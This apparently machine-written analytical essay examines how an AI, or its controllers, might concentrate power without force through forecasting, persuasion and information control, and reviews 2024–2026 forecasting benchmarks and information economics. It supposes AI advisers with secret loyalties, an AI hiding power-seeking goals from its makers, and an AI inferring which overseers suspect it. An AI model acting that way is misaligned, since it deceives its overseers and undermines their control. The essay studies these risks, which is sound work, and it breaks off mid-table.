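# Gaining Power Through AI Forecasting, Persuasion and Information Control Instead of Force

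## What it would mean to gain power by knowing more

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including who would cause it, by what means, and what would have to fail for them to succeed. In several threat models about advanced AI, one actor ends up in charge of the world, and the final step is often violent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the usual version, in which whoever first builds an AI far beyond human ability uses the lead to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by military action. In a less familiar threat model, an AI system, or the people who control one, gains lasting power without force by forecasting events better than anyone else, persuading people better, and controlling what they know.

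The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours tells an invented story of this kind in *Extreme power concentration*. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists do. The government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block Apex's merger with another developer, Paradox AI. The council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if he does. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, usually Apex or Paradox products, hear a persuasive case that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies' executives control the systems that handle the briefings, the news analysis and most of the draft proposals,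 so they never need to seize the council outright, though they could.

Nobody in the story fires a shot or visibly breaks a law. But AI companies already pay most federal taxes by 2032, and the merged company would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI, so some of the power that the story attributes to good advice comes from money and hardware.

### Terms

*Epistemic dominance* is a large and lasting advantage over all rivals in knowing, predicting and shaping what others believe. *Force* is physical violence or the credible threat of it, including arrest and armed seizure. *Power concentration* means that one person, small group or AI system makes the decisions that matter, and others cannot check or remove them. Epistemic dominance does not guarantee power concentration. For example, an intelligence agency may know far more than the legislators who oversee it, but they can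 still vote to take away its budget.

Three more terms describe the means of gaining power. *Persuasion* is changing people's beliefs, preferences or actions through communication, honest or not. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Information control* is power over which facts, arguments and signals reach people.

The idea of a decisive advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of the book, uses his definition of a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every move an opponent could make. Here, a *decisive advantage*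 means a lead large enough that its holder could achieve lasting control even if all rivals opposed it.

The clause about opposition matters because power can concentrate without a decisive advantage when rivals who could have stopped it see no reason to. Apex wins the merger fight because almost nobody resists, and an alarmed Congress might have beaten it in 2032. An actor that gains power this way needs a smaller lead, but its plan fails if enough people notice in time.

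Bostrom also listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, the next post in the same reading group, summarises them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation means the skills an AI would use to win human support, escape confinement and steer people towards a course of action. Forecasting belongs under strategizing. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A chatbot that out-argues every individual it meets does not have the social manipulation superpower if newspapers, opposition parties and their own chatbots can together counter its arguments.

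Bostrom considered victory by persuasion. He imagined a front-runner so far ahead that it persuades other nations to disarm with a propaganda campaign promoting global unity. He also thought that an AI acting for itself might hijack political processes and bias the flow of information, though he suspected this would be slow compared with building its own molecular machinery. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a national AI project could gain a decisive advantage through "super-persuasion" instead of physical attack, cyberattack or economic power.

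### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI can give its user much better foresight than rivals have.
2. AI can shift people's beliefs and choices to a degree that matters politically.
3. Defenders cannot cancel these gains, whether with AI of their own or by other means.
4. Few actors hold the capability, and they hold it for long enough to use it.
5. The gains convert into control that lasts.

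The conclusion is that some person, group or AI system concentrates power without force. It requires premises 3, 4 and 5, and at least one of premises 1 and 2. This limits how much any striking result about forecasting or persuasion can prove. If someone is certain of premises 1 and 2, and gives premises 3, 4 and 5 a 50% chance each, assuming the ones before it hold, the conclusion has a one in eight chance.

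Researchers can test premises 1 and 2. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. This objection mostly doesn't apply to forecasting and persuasion, because researchers can score a forecast against what happened and compare people who heard an argument with people who did not. No one can run a trial of premise 5, so the evidence for it has to come from history and theory.

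In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a spectacular gain in physical power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a man does to a mouse, but Davis asks what follows if the comparison is more like an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice, but this makes little difference to how mice live.

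The premises cover two versions of the threat, one in which humans use a loyal AI and one in which the AI acts for itself. Human plotters already want power, but they have to fear each other. Bostrom pointed out that if sixty people out of a hundred seize power, nothing obvious stops thirty-five of the sixty from doing it again to the other twenty-five. A single unified AI does not face this risk, but it needs goals that reward gaining power, and it must either hide them from its makers or win its makers over. *Secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent user, falls between the two versions. In the Apex story, the council's advisers have a secret loyalty because they work for the council but quietly favour the company.

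### Winning decisions, setting agendas, shaping wants

Political theorists were arguing about control without violence long before AI. Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (2005) distinguishes three dimensions of power. The most visible is winning decisions. Robert Dahl studied who got their way in New Haven when preferences openly clashed, and found that different groups prevailed on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that power also lies in setting the agenda, so that some grievances never become issues. Lukes thought both accounts missed a deeper dimension, shaping what people want. If A can get B to want what suits A, an observer will see no conflict to study.

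Lukes's best illustration is Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring cities in Indiana, equally polluted and with similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and for years the company hardly had to say anything to keep dirty air from becoming an issue, because its reputation for power was enough.

Forecasting helps most with winning decisions, because a party that knows how a vote will go knows which votes to call. It also helps with agenda-setting, because a company that sees a grievance coming can defuse it before anyone voices it. Information control is agenda-setting almost by definition, and Lukes also lists it, along with the mass media and socialisation, as an ordinary way of controlling thought. Persuasion can win the vote at hand or, over years, change what voters want. In the Apex story,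 the forecast of economic collapse serves as agenda-setting by keeping the merger from becoming a public fight.

According to Lukes, any claim that A exercised power over B implies that B would have thought or acted differently without A. Open conflict provides evidence for this, because we know what B wanted. The deepest kind of power can leave B seemingly content, so an observer needs other evidence to detect it. A randomised persuasion experiment can provide that evidence, because the control group shows what people would have believed otherwise, but a whole society under one information system has no control group.

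Lukes's definition of power raises a second difficulty. He says A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary to B's interests, and he leaves B to identify those interests by choosing independently of A's power. Total information control would remove that independence. But the political scientist James Scott doubted that domination shapes people's wants so deeply. Studying slaves, serfs and other subordinate groups, he argued that their apparent consent was often a public performance and that they continued to dissent out of their rulers' sight. If he is right, shaping wants is harder than it looks to rulers, and premise 5 must account for populations that comply without believing.

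### What would count as takeover

Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. By this definition, the scenario with a loyal AI is not a takeover, even if the resulting rule is complete, because humans hold the power at the end.

Bales, a philosopher, distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over is always held over someone, but it need not disempower them, since a coach may hold it over a willing team. Power-to can grow without anyone losing. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to, and her patients benefit too. Bales shows that a tempting argument mixes up the two meanings: AI systems will gain power, one party's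 power is another's loss, and so humans will lose. The reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, while the claim about loss holds only for illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination.

Foresight is power-to, meaning the ability to get things done. A company that predicts harvest failures better than anyone else can sell its forecasts and leave farmers, insurers and governments all better off. The argument needs Premise 5 to get from this ability to rule over other people, and evidence of forecasting skill, however good, does not establish that premise.

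Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, one of which is domination. The second is incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build decent lives for themselves, for example because they lose food, shelter or social ties. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses influence over the course of civilisation. A population whose opinions an AI had shaped might live comfortably and go on voting. In a footnote citing Lukes, Bales judges that this is not strictly disenfranchisement, because human beliefs and preferences still steer events, but that it raises similar issues. That seems right, and it means that we can't tell whether power has concentrated just by checking that elections still take place.

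Bales also acknowledges that the case for human disempowerment is harder to make without force. It is most straightforward if force is an AI's best way to use human labour and remove human threats. But humans would retaliate against force with the AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among rival systems, so an AI might do better by trading peacefully. Bales allows that it could still gain power over people through economic leverage and social manipulation, but anyone making the argument then has to explain why such dealings would disempower us.

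His point about timing is especially relevant to persuasion. An AI has reason to seek power over humans only while it is strong enough to get it and still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their opposition. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and doubts that it must exist. An AI acting for itself would have reason to persuade a legislature only inside the zone. Humans using a loyal AI have more motives, because people want office, admiration and obedience for their own sake.

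### Neighbouring ideas

A military coup with AI help differs from gaining power by knowing more because it relies on weapons to make people obey, though better forecasts might help plan it. 80,000 Hours describes how military AI systems that answer to one official, have secret loyalties or are hacked could let whoever commands them take over a country. In the same article, it treats "epistemic interference", the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and coordinate, as a separate route to extreme power concentration that probably would not be enough in isolation. It expects the danger to come from combining routes, since control of information makes it easier to gather wealth and seize institutions. It also considers whether an actor with an enormous lead in skilled AI labour could use superhuman strategy and persuasion to convince others to cede power, but calls this even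 closer to science fiction than a robot coup.

Gradual disempowerment differs from epistemic dominance in that it has no victor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they need people's labour and thinking. That need weakens if machines replace workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and people without wages can no longer steer the economy through what they buy. Firms and ministries hand work to AI in response to competition, so this can happen without anyone wanting the overall result. Under epistemic dominance, some actor gains the influence that others lose. Removing that actor or breaking its lead would help, but would do little against gradual disempowerment. The two could still reinforce each other, because the paper expects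 AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour at about the time when citizens lose their economic leverage.

If fabricated video and machine-written text leave everyone less sure of what is true, society is worse off, but nobody has gained a lead. Confusion becomes part of this threat model only when someone can see through it and others cannot. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that very fast AI progress would favour those with the best systems and the most computing power, because they might be the only ones still able to follow events.

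### Four cases at the boundary

**Blackmail with true secrets.** An AI that reads enough of the public record could find compromising facts about half a parliament. Bachrach and Baratz, as Lukes reports them, call it coercion when A secures B's compliance by threatening a deprivation, so blackmail is coercive even when every word of it is true. It is still not force in the sense used here. A threat to reveal an affair draws its strength from knowledge, and it belongs inside the threat model. A threat to reveal a crime is less clear-cut, because the prospect of arrest does the frightening, and arrest is force, borrowed from the state. (Bachrach and Baratz would draw the line elsewhere. They class manipulation itself as a kind of force, on the ground that the target complies without recognising the source or nature of the demand.)

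**Hacking for information.** Breaking into a ministry's email is a crime, but it is not violence. It counts as gaining power by knowing more if the intruder uses the stolen messages to make better forecasts or target persuasion better. But if the intruder uses stolen information to take command of drones or shut down air defences, the power comes from control over someone else's weapons, and the case belongs with coups.

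**Honest persuasion that wins an election.** Lukes answers both yes and no to the question of whether rational persuasion is a form of power. A causes B to think differently, but B accepts the reasons freely, so the reasons seem more responsible for the change than A does. Honest persuasion belongs in the threat model as a means of gaining power, because an actor who alone had a superb AI advocate might never need to lie. But winning one election falls well short of concentrating power, since opponents can reply and voters can remove the winner next time. That changes if the winner's advocate is so good, and so far out of rivals' reach, that voters never remove the winner.

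One of the readers discussing *Superintelligence 8* worried about a trading AI that gathers trillions and gives its owners dangerous leverage. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it tolerated that much dominance by a single actor. A trader who grows rich by forecasting satisfies premise 1 and has a great deal of power-to, but wealth on this scale lasts only as long as other people honour the contracts behind it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly thought that an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have many of its productive assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Someone who gains power without force must still keep it from people willing to use force, and predicting that they will confiscate it does not stop them.

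## How accurately AI systems forecast events

Premise 1 is that AI can give its user much better foresight than rivals. The best evidence comes from tournaments in which AI systems and skilled people estimate the probabilities of future events. By late 2026, the leading AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months and depend on public information. Nobody has shown that they forecast much better, so this evidence does not establish premise 1.

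### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0. For example:

- A forecaster gives rain on Monday an 80% chance, and it rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- She gives rain on Tuesday a 30% chance, and it stays dry: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

Her Brier score is the average, 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

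Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they really believe. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when q equals p. The first term is uncertainty that she can't remove without learning something new about the event. Gaps between good forecasters therefore tend to be small. For example, saying 80% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01 to the expected score.

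### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tests models on questions that nobody can answer yet, because a model tested on past events may have read about the outcome in its training data or may find it with a search tool. In *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), analysts at the forecasting platform Metaculus cite this risk as a reason to distrust several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, people with a proven record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments.

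Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions", which the institute takes from platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates about data series such as share prices and economic statistics.

The human baseline comes from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered questions from a single round. AI developers have submitted forecasts on other questions since then, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever got easier questions. The institute corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat that price. Dominus (2026),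 in *The Copier Line*, calculated from the public data that the superforecasters had a raw score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, compared with 0.1003 for the market. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173.

*ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters beat the best language model when the benchmark began. In a February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake the human baseline by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. That July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, filters the results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability.

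The institute tested whether each leading system differed from the superforecasters in accuracy. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if no real difference exists, so none of these results is strong evidence of a difference, though they don't prove equality either. Many of the 95% confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute says the results fit parity better than outperformance. On market questions, Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted score at −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055, compared with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters.

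AI looks stronger on dataset questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters there in July, though on a preliminary leaderboard.

### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus compares AI systems with active human forecasters, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest. In it, 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions, and ten professionals with excellent records on the platform answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last ninety minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, combined their forecasts into a team forecast, and did the same for the professionals.

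If an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). For example, if the bots gave the event a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score −15.4. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brought the series up to date in December.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | p-value |
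|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

An average of −20 means the bots gave roughly 18% less probability than the professionals to what actually happened, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. A p-value of 0.935 on such a small gap implies a margin of error of around six points either way, so the summer data are also consistent with a modest real lead for either team.

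The professionals still look better individually. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. They also beat the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about fifty questions a season, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

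Seven of the ten best bot makers in the spring contest were hobbyists who built on commercial models that anyone can pay to use. This counts against premise 4, the claim that few actors will hold the capability.

### A frozen baseline and easy questions

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters in *Not So Fast*, a reply from July 2026. Its main complaint is that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with humans who forecast once, in 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company says teams consistently outperform individuals, so the baseline understates what superforecasters can do.

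The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contests are a better test because their professionals forecast the same questions as the bots at about the same time and can talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment could still cite these contests in its favour because the professionals had won every published round by a large margin, but the spring and summer results have since removed most of that support.

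A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench post *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members. The human baseline is probably stronger than a typical superforecaster but weaker than a good team.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions, half of which come from data series, where a computer can look up past values faster than any person. It says some of the market questions are similar, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers get many attempts, so some system will eventually beat the human score by luck.

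Results from Metaculus partly support the objection about data. In spring the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. But a year earlier the bots had lost by 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions, so most of their improvement can't come from looking up numbers.

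### Can anyone beat the market price?

Everyone who answers a market question on ForecastBench, humans included, sees the market's price from ten days before the deadline, so a forecaster could get a respectable score by copying it. Dominus therefore tested whether forecasters did better than the price they were shown. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests.

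Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus considers it fair to report these results because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. But about ninety entries could plausibly be no better or worse than the price, and about two of those would pass the uncorrected test by luck alone.

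In its own runs, the institute tested how much the price helps by giving models without search tools the same questions with and without it. On the benchmark's 0–100 index, where higher is better, always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the typical model did worse by adjusting it. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

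Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecasting US interest-rate decisions matched the market but did not beat it. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, while a single wrong forecast at 100% is penalized by a full point.

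The lack of a proven edge over the market doesn't rule one out. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to do better. The superforecasters' record also rests on only 57 questions. Still, this is the most damaging result for premise 1 so far. An AI that only matches the market price gives its owner no lead over rivals, who can look the price up. A lead would have to come from forecasting questions that have no market, or from spotting where the price is wrong. A record of trading profits could help settle whether any AI can spot such errors.

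### From parity to far better

An AI's forecasting would be a superpower in Bostrom's sense only if it were substantially better than everyone else's combined. The price in a busy market is a reasonable proxy for everyone else's combined knowledge. The superforecasters beat that price by 0.0173, perhaps by luck, and Cassi beat it by slightly more.

Nobody knows how far below these scores a forecaster could get. A perfect clairvoyant would score zero, but part of every score comes from uncertainty that no analysis of the available evidence can remove. AI has a lot of room to improve if that part is small, but if it is large, superforecasters are already near the limit and a far more intelligent system would gain little on such questions. The institute warns against treating the superforecasters' median as a ceiling, and nothing about human skill suggests that progress should stop there.

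The pace of improvement is a better guide. In October 2025 the institute estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year and would match superforecasters around November 2026. They seem to have done so slightly early. If the trend continues for another year, AI will lead superforecasters by about as much as superforecasters were measured to lead the market. That would be impressive, but it would still leave the AI's owner uncertain about much of the future. The lead could also be much larger, because AI progress has sped up in other fields.

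Rivals could also use AI to improve their forecasts. In an experiment with 991 people, also described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an assistant built on the now old GPT-4 Turbo improved human forecasts by 24–28%. Premise 1 concerns a lead over rivals who may have a good AI of their own, and contests between bots and professionals don't measure that lead.

### Reading people

Someone trying to gain power may care more about what a particular minister is hiding than about oil prices. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, summarised two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). One finding was that AI models can infer hidden information.

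This ability could matter more to this threat than skill in forecasting tournaments does. Competitors answering a public forecasting question have much the same evidence, but only people who took part in a private conversation or can read the transcript have the evidence from it. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people would have evidence that no rival could buy. If an AI were acting for itself, the same ability would help it work out which of its overseers suspect it.

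A model that infers hidden facts more often than chance is still far from reading minds reliably. Suppose a ruler screens 1,000 officials, ten of whom are plotting against him, with a model that is right 90% of the time about plotters and loyalists alike. It would correctly flag nine plotters and wrongly flag 99 loyal officials. A ruler who doesn't mind punishing the innocent could use the model anyway, but one who needs the officials' cooperation would have to check the results by other means. Officials who know about the screening might also stop talking openly to AI systems, an effect that a study of ordinary conversations would not capture.

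### What the tests leave out

The spring Metaculus questions all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes longer-range questions, but most of its questions resolved so far are about the near future. A plan to gain lasting power might take a decade, as it does in the Apex story, and small errors in forecasting each step would add up.

Coups, wars and financial crashes matter greatly to anyone seeking power, but they are so rare that misjudging their odds barely affects a forecaster's average Brier score. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events that really have a 5% chance worsens their Brier score by only 0.0016 per question on average, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' lead over the market. Two forecasters with nearly identical scores could therefore differ greatly in how well they predict such events.

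Tournament organisers need questions they can settle from public evidence. They can ask whether a government will fall by June, but they can't easily score a forecast of what five generals agreed in private if the plan never becomes known. AI might be much better or much worse at forecasting secret plans than at answering tournament questions.

Tournament forecasters predict events that they don't influence, but someone seeking power needs to predict the effects of her own actions, such as publishing a document, buying a newspaper or backing a candidate. She can check only the forecast for the option she picks. Her opponents may also change their plans once they guess hers. In the Apex story, the president never manages to block the merger, so nobody finds out whether the forecast of collapse was accurate, biased or invented.

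## What a better forecast is worth

If an AI could forecast much better than anyone else, how much wealth or leverage its owner gained would depend largely on how other people reacted. Knowing more never hurts someone when nobody else reacts to what she knows. An investor with a small, steady edge could in theory multiply her money without limit, but her trades move prices against her, and people who know how good her forecasts are have reason to stop dealing with her.

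### Deciding alone

A company is deciding whether to build a factory that will earn $100 million if a subsidy bill passes and lose $100 million if the bill doesn't. The bill has a 50% chance of passing. Without a forecast, building has an expected payoff of zero. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, the company builds only when the forecast is favourable, and its expected payoff rises to $30 million. The expected payoff is $40 million if the forecast is right 90% of the time and $50 million if it is always right.

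The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. If adding random noise to a good source of information can reproduce a poor one, then anyone who decides alone does at least as well with the good source, whatever their choices and payoffs. In the factory example, reversing one in eight of the 90% forecasts at random turns them into 80% forecasts. The better source can't leave the company worse off, because the company can always ignore it.

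But the better source may also be worth nothing, depending on the decision. If the factory would lose $300 million without the law, building makes sense only when the law's chance of passing exceeds 75%. A forecast that is right 70% of the time would never justify building, so it has no value, while one that is right 80% of the time is worth $10 million.

De Neufville thinks forecasts may be harder to use than to make, because decision-makers struggle to act on the probability of one outcome alone. They also need to know why that outcome is likely, what would change it, and how the alternatives compare. Human forecasters are often too slow and expensive to answer all these questions, but an AI could.

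### Compounding a small edge

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), the engineer John Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries results while bookmakers are still taking bets at the old odds. Kelly showed that if those odds are fair, the gambler's money can grow exponentially, at a maximum rate equal to the rate at which the wire carries information.

For example, a contract costs $0.50 and pays $1 if an event happens. The market price implies a 50% chance, but an AI correctly puts the chance at 60%. If p is the true chance and q is the price, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of one's wealth, which here is 20%. A win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. The expected growth in the logarithm of wealth is

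0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per bet.

At that rate, wealth doubles in about 34 bets and grows more than 900-fold in 340. The AI's information is only 0.029 bits per bet. A wire that was never wrong would carry one bit per bet, and the gambler could double her money every time.

Under this rule, an overconfident gambler bets too much. If the true chance is 55% and she still stakes 20%, her expected growth is almost zero, even though every bet is favourable. Traders who know their estimates are uncertain often stake less. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a Polymarket trading system that stakes a quarter of Kelly's amount.

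### Trades that move the price

Kelly's gambler can bet any amount at the same odds, but on a real exchange large purchases drive up the price. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a trader who knows what an asset is worth. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, and their orders help to hide hers. Market makers, the dealers who set the price, see only the total of all orders, so they raise the price when that total is high.

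In the version with a single round of trading, each share that the informed trader buys raises the price by a small amount, λ. If the true value is g above the starting price, buying x shares earns her x(g − λx). This is largest when x = g/2λ, so she stops when her own buying has closed half the gap. Market makers set λ according to how much informed trading they expect. On average, her profit is

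½ × σᵥ × σᵤ,

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders.

Suppose a share's value typically differs from its price by $10, and uninformed orders typically add up to 10,000 shares bought or sold. The informed trader then expects to make $50,000. Neither more wealth nor a better AI would raise that profit, because her wealth is not in the formula and she already knows exactly what the share is worth. To make more, she needs more uninformed people to trade with or more mispriced assets.

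Competition cuts the profit further. If ten traders know the share's value and trade independently, each makes about $2,900 by the same equations. Selling the same forecaster to ten hedge funds would remove most of its value to each fund, so premise 4, that few actors hold the capability, matters even for making money.

### When others know how good the forecasts are

Market makers in Kyle's model don't know which orders come from the informed trader. If they did, they might refuse to trade. Suppose the owner of an AI known to be accurate offers 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a law passes. She would do this only if her AI put the chance above 50%, so anyone who trusts the AI should refuse to sell. If she raises her offer to 60 cents, they should conclude that the chance is above 60% and refuse again.

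The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982. Their theorem assumes that traders are rational, interpret evidence in the same way, and have already made every trade they want for reasons such as insurance. New private information then gives them no reason to trade. If everyone knows that everyone is willing to trade, and knows that everyone knows it, and so on, nobody can expect to gain from the trade.

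Real people trade anyway because they need cash, want insurance, enjoy betting or overrate their own judgement. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) describes both hedgers and gamblers on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. An environmental hedge fund used a contract on California's carbon auction to protect itself against a risk. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some institutions trade against small bettors' biases, such as overpaying for long shots.

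An owner who wants trading profits should therefore hide how good her AI is, which makes it hard to also get governments to follow its advice, because she would have to show them how good it is.

Outside markets, information can leave its owner worse off. Suppose a steelmaker is considering a contract to buy ore from a mine at a fixed price for a year. The market price will jump once, and is equally likely to do so in spring or autumn. After signing, the mine can honour the contract or break it in one of those seasons to sell the ore elsewhere. Breaking it pays only if the mine picks the right season. The table lists the mine's payoff first.

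| | Mine honours contract | Mine breaks it in the right season | Mine breaks it in the wrong season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmaker signs | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Steelmaker refuses | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a forecast, breaking the contract earns the mine 1.5 on average and honouring it earns 2, so the mine would honour it. The steelmaker can see this and signs. If the mine has an AI that predicts the season of the jump, breaking the contract would earn it 3. A steelmaker who knows about the AI therefore refuses to sign, and the mine gets 1. If the steelmaker doesn't know about the AI, it signs and the mine gets 3.

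This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which covers people whose surroundings don't react to what they know. The mine could save the deal by agreeing to a penalty of more than 1 for breaking the contract. Otherwise it has a reason for secrecy, as does a government that reads the other side's messages during treaty talks. In the Apex story, council members who understood how well the company's AI could predict them might have refused to use its advisers.

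### Private gain and social gain

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that foresight can also make its owner richer without making society richer. Suppose a trader learns that frost has killed Brazil's coffee crop an hour before everyone else does. She buys coffee at the old price and profits when it rises, but the people who sold to her lose what she gains, and there is no more coffee than before. If she had instead learned of the frost a month ahead and warned the farmers, they might have saved some of the crop.

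Public foresight can even do harm. If everyone knew which houses would burn down next year, nobody could insure them, and owners who had expected to share the risk would bear it alone. (People could still move their furniture out, so the forecast would have some value.)

Hirshleifer's distinction helps predict how much resistance a forecaster would meet. Speculators profit at other people's expense, so the losers have reason to demand rules against speculation or leave the market. A company that uses forecasts to prevent shortages can grow while benefiting its customers, who may then defend it. Gaining power this way looks slower than gaining it through speculation, but it is probably harder to stop.

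### What AI forecasters have earned

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the founder as Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, and gives the total as roughly $1.9 million. Agarwal was announcing an investment in Preseen, so he has an interest in the story. Another company, FutureSearch, told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

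FutureSearch (2026) publishes its results, and its August figures are more mixed. For comparison, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and later had them trade on Polymarket too.

| Trader and market | Money | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, Kalshi | Real | Seven months | $35 to about $1.9 million |
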